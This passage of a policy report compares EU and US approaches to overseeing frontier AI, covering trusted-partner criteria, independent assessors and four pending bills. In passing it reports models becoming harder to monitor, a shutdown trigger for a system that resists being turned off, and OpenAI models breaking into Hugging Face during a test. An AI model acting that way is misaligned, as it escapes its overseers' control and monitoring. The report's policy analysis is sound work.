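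Complying with the code appears manageable for large developers. The five named in Kroet's report were still on the list a year later. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its existing safety work fitted the code. This is weak evidence, because a company that left the code would still be subject to the Act. There is even less evidence about small developers of frontier models, since most small signatories probably have no model covered by the safety chapter.

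A second complaint is that rules and standards cannot keep up with the technology. Official European standards have been slow, and their late arrival was one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. But the experts finished the code in about ten months, and it asks companies to follow the "state of the art" instead of fixed methods. This makes the code vaguer, but it has aged fairly well. In 2025 it already said that the AI Office should be told if a model's written reasoning had become harder for humans to read. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

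Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. A model report may have to describe a new training technique or a discovery about how to make models more capable, either of which would be very valuable to a rival. Article 78 requires officials and their experts to keep such information confidential, but a foreign intelligence service could still try to steal it, and reports from several leading developers would be held in one office.

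Developers can reduce the risk in testing without refusing access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) proposes safeguards for remote tests that would protect both the evaluators' work and the developer's model, whose weights would not have to leave the company. A written report is harder to protect this way because its purpose is to tell officials how the model works. The AI Office could limit the damage from a theft by reading the most sensitive passages on the developer's premises.

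Other critics think the code asks too little. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. This is true of the code, under which each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can read and challenge the justification, but it has no common standard for comparing companies' criteria. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which companies would have to disclose but could still make as they see fit. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

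The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not say which companies had received them. The Office has also appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing, but it has not announced a compulsory test of any model.

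The EU's AI Office may not have enough staff to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

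## Proposals for published partner criteria, independent assessors and legislation

The European code requires developers to publish how they choose the outside evaluators who assess models after release. Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners in the American framework and federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. The framework would stay voluntary under this proposal, whereas several bills in Congress would write parts of the review into law.

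### Who would check the NSA

Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it. If the benchmark contained faulty questions, only the people who had written or approved them could notice. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profit companies run for a government sponsor. She names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

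Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. An outside firm tests each service and reports its findings, and officials decide whether to authorise it. But FedRAMP's assessors work from a published list of security controls, so a cloud company can prepare for the test and dispute a finding. A developer couldn't prepare for a classified benchmark or dispute its results, even if the assessor were good.

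Liu considers the centres independent because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. They don't rely on developers' money and have no stake in whether a particular model is designated, so they are more independent of developers than the auditors whom companies hire under the White House accord. But they aren't independent of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The Pentagon sponsors all four centres, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Liu sees the centres' existing work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre that depends on an agency for future funding has a reason not to embarrass it.

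How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. A centre would probably be happy to report that a tenth of the test questions had wrong answers, since the NSA would want to know. It would be much less likely to report that the Director had raised the threshold after a call from a favoured company.

An assessor with a different funder would be better placed to catch political interference. The Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested in its May letter that the administration consider a role for them. The laboratories have less at stake in the NSA's reputation, though some may want early access to the models themselves. Alternatively, the Pentagon's centres could do the assessments if they had to send every report to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

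Adding an assessor takes time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. A centre could check the benchmark whenever the NSA changed the test, without using any of a developer's 30-day government access period. Repeating the test on every model would use part of that period. If it took ten days, a third of the period would be gone, so it makes sense to repeat the test only when a developer disputes the result.

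### Possible grounds for choosing partners

Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish "function-based" criteria, which would depend on what an organisation does. The hard part is deciding which functions should count. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that reviews of medicines, vehicles and environmental permits already involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine.

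A role in critical infrastructure is the obvious criterion for choosing partners, because protecting infrastructure is one of the order's purposes for early access. But a hospital or water company buys most of its software, so if it finds a flaw in a supplier's product, it can only report the flaw and wait for a patch. If partners were chosen for their ability to fix flaws, the suppliers would get early access instead, and the hospital would benefit once it had installed their patches. This criterion would also favour large technology companies, which already tend to get new models first.

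Security requirements can exclude the organisations that most need help. Those that can afford background checks, managed devices and constant monitoring probably already have competent staff looking for flaws. The rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order singles out for help often lack such staff.

A rule on ownership or nationality would keep models away from companies that a hostile government controls. But a strict rule requiring American ownership would also exclude companies that run American infrastructure, such as National Grid, a British company that delivers electricity in New York and Massachusetts. A rule based on infrastructure would give National Grid high priority.

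Officials could also favour organisations whose work protects many smaller ones. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners for their reach, which mostly meant large companies. But a volunteer whose code runs inside thousands of products may protect just as many people, even though volunteers rarely have a security team and don't operate infrastructure.

### Four applicants

Suppose four applicants want early access to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections:

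- A large American bank writes and repairs much of its own software and has a security team on duty day and night. It doesn't supply software to anyone else.
- A group of four rural American hospitals has two computer staff and buys all its software.
- An unpaid American maintainer looks after a free file-compression library in her spare time, using a laptop that she shares with her family. Thousands of products include her code, many of them from small firms.
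- A power company in an allied country maintains its own control software and protects it well. It has no American customers.

| Rule | Bank | Rural hospitals | Maintainer | Allied power company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates American critical infrastructure | In | In | Out | Out |
| Can fix the flaws it finds | In | Out | In | In |
| Keeps its own systems secure | In | Out | Out | In |
| Is American | In | In | In | Out |
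| Protects many smaller organisations | Out | Out | In | Out |

A framework that required applicants to meet all five rules would admit nobody. If it required any three, the bank and the maintainer would get in but the hospitals would not, although the order specifically mentions rural hospitals. Small changes in wording can also change who gets in. If the first rule also covered allied infrastructure, the power company would meet three rules and be admitted.

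Officials can avoid some of these conflicts by offering different kinds of access, so that a weak applicant gets a safer form of help instead of a rejection. The hospitals lack the staff to make much use of Heron, but the company that supplies their patient records system could use it to repair that system. The maintainer could work in a locked-down online workspace, so that a thief who took her laptop would not get the model. The power company could apply through its own government's cyber agency, which would vouch for it.

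A House draft from June contains similar ideas. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), it would give open-source maintainers funding and controlled access to selected frontier models. It offers small and rural infrastructure operators only an outreach plan to tell them about threats and where to get help, which would be useful but would not repair the hospitals' software.

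### Preventing favouritism

Officials can apply even clear criteria dishonestly. In Adam Conner's example for the Center for American Progress, they secretly give only one political party early access. Because a frontier model can do much more than find software flaws, a party that had one a month early could use it to analyse voter data or write advertisements.

The party might also have a legitimate reason to apply. Russian hackers stole the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016, so both parties have good cause to search their systems for weaknesses. An official could cite that threat when admitting one party and never act on the other's application.

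Requiring written reasons would make this harder. The official would have to record which criterion the party met. They could not rely on the infrastructure rule, because the Department of Homeland Security counts voting systems as critical infrastructure but not parties or campaigns. The rejected party would also get written reasons, and any inspector could compare the two documents.

A published list of partners works only if it comes out in time. Suppose one political party gets access to a model on 1 October 2028 and general release follows on 15 November. Withholding the names until general release would normally protect partners from thieves, but here voters would not see the list until after the election on 7 November. Officials should therefore offer all political organisations access on the same day and the same terms, or exclude them all.

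Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the company under review. Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon in November. If the rule treated the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, as a single agency, NSA staff could not review Anthropic's models. The order names nobody to replace them, so a recusal rule would need to name a substitute, and CAISI would be the natural choice.

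Conner also imagines a president who restricts one company's model while allowing the release of one from a rival in which his family has invested. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not apply to presidents. Keeping White House staff out of decisions about individual companies would help, but the government says the National Cyber Director's office, which is part of the White House, collects the lists of proposed partners.

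The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senator Mark Warner, would set up a pilot programme for sharing intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. The bill would bar the NSA from choosing participants in a way that gives one company a competitive advantage over another, and from excluding a company because of its political views. These rules would not apply to early users of a model, but Congress could extend them to those users by adding a sentence or two.

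Rotation would stop the same companies from getting every new model first. It suits security firms, which compete with one another and can turn a few weeks' lead into sales. It makes less sense for a power grid operator, which would have to give up its place just as its staff had learned to use the tool.

An appeal has to be quick because Heron's partners have the model for only 42 days before general release, and an appeal that took two months would end after the release. Someone who took no part in the original decision could rule within ten days, and an applicant that won too late for one model could have priority for the next.

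### Four bills in Congress

None of the main bills contains criteria for trusted partners. They mostly cover what developers must give the government and when the government can stop a model.

The earliest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its terms. The other three date from July 2026. They are Warner's bill and two U.S. House bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* and the *FRONTIER Act*, each with sponsors from both parties.

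| Bill | Who it covers | What the government could do | Limits on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Test models, demand code, training data and weights, and bar release by developers that do not comply | Congress must approve any new definition of a covered model, and the programme ends after seven years unless renewed |
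| Secure AI Development Act | Providers of models that are, or could be modified to be, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health | Obtain the weights at least 21 days before release | Officials cannot block release or demand changes, and providers can contest registration |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took over $100 million of computing | Order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident | The company can ask for reconsideration and then go to a federal appeals court |
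| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Written findings, a hearing, time limits and court review of final orders |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the most demanding proposal. The Energy Department would test covered models, and a developer that released one without taking part, even as open weights, would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for government oversight, including possible nationalisation, in case its tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise.

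Warner's bill would require developers to give the government access to their models, but they could ignore the security advice the NSA would send them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The law firm notes that the bill does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 21 days or if the government and the developer disagree about the results. That period contains only 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the European code treats as appropriate for most tests.

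The bill is also unclear about which release those 21 days are counted back from when trusted partners get a model early. If giving Heron to the partners on 31 March counts as introducing it into commerce, the NSA must have the weights by 10 March. If only the general release on 12 May counts, the deadline is 21 April, three weeks after the partners start using the model.

A new board at NIST would decide which capabilities bring a model under Warner's bill. Its members would include officials from NIST, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, as well as outside experts, some from AI companies. They would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of decisions that would benefit them or their employers. The board comes close to meeting Liu's objection because the NSA would no longer set the standard alone. The bill would also let infrastructure operators, and the companies that maintain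 their systems, test a model in a secure government facility before release. The bank and the hospitals would probably qualify, and the maintainer might too if officials treated one volunteer as a "private sector entity".

The Kill Switch Act applies after something has gone wrong. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown if, for example, a system resisted being turned off, or behaved in a way its developer had not intended and killed at least ten people. The bill's definition of these incidents excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the law would not have covered the year's best-known incident. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that the same incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to try to add language on containing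 models to the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors for routine checks. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hide a bad report. A verifier that lost its independence from the industry would lose its licence. The accord's auditors work under no such rules. In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

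### How the bills would restrain the government

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed limits on emergency powers. Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. The Secretary would have to publish the final order, redacted where necessary. No official, including the President, could use any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

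These limits would have helped Anthropic less than they seem to. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have 30 days to rule on a request for a hearing, but the controls on Fable lasted only 18 days, so a similar shutdown could end before a judge could review it. Anthropic would have received an explanation, and Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the Secretary might still be able to use export controls by citing foreign access to sensitive technology instead of an imminent catastrophe.

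Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could go to court sooner. It would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would stay in force in the meantime unless the court intervened. Warner's bill has no special provision on court review, so developers would probably have to rely on the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which still gives them more recourse than they have against export controls.

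Conner wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on a model. None of the three 2026 bills provides for this, and it would be difficult to arrange. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can generally reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

The bills also protect developers' secrets unevenly. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from FOIA, and the Kill Switch Act exempts nonpublic information that companies submit. Warner's bill exempts incident reports and threat information, but its section on handing over weights has no such exemption. Existing FOIA exemptions would almost certainly cover the weights. The more serious gap is that the section does not limit what the NSA may do with the weights or require it to delete them. Without such terms in the law, a developer could not easily claim that the government had broken a promise,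 as Monsanto did for its data from the 1970s.

### The case for staying voluntary

That gap in Warner's bill is a good reason to be careful about compelling developers to take part. A developer that volunteers can insist on API access, restrict the NSA to testing and refuse to hand over the weights. A law that required the weights without limiting their use would remove this bargaining power and give developers nothing in return. The export controls have already made refusal riskier, but developers can still negotiate.

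Statutes also go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The small hacking model imagined in the previous section took at most about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is 7% of the threshold in that bill and in Hawley and Blumenthal's. If developers learned to build dangerous models with so little computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them, whereas the NSA can change its classified benchmark at any time.

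A president can change or abandon a voluntary system overnight. The five senators who questioned the administration in August argued that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They are right, and without a statute courts also have little to enforce.

As a middle option, the administration might create a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a body could hire experts and revise its rules faster than Congress. But brokers obey FINRA because the law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI version could discipline only the companies that chose to join, and the largest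 of them would probably write its rules.

Legislation is unlikely to settle the matter soon. None of the four bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

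The midterm elections may change that. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill will still have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance to pass lighter rules. A law that mainly restrained officials might appeal to companies and to Trump's critics, but Trump would have to give up some of his own power by signing it. NIST could publish criteria for trusted partners without waiting for the elections or a new law.
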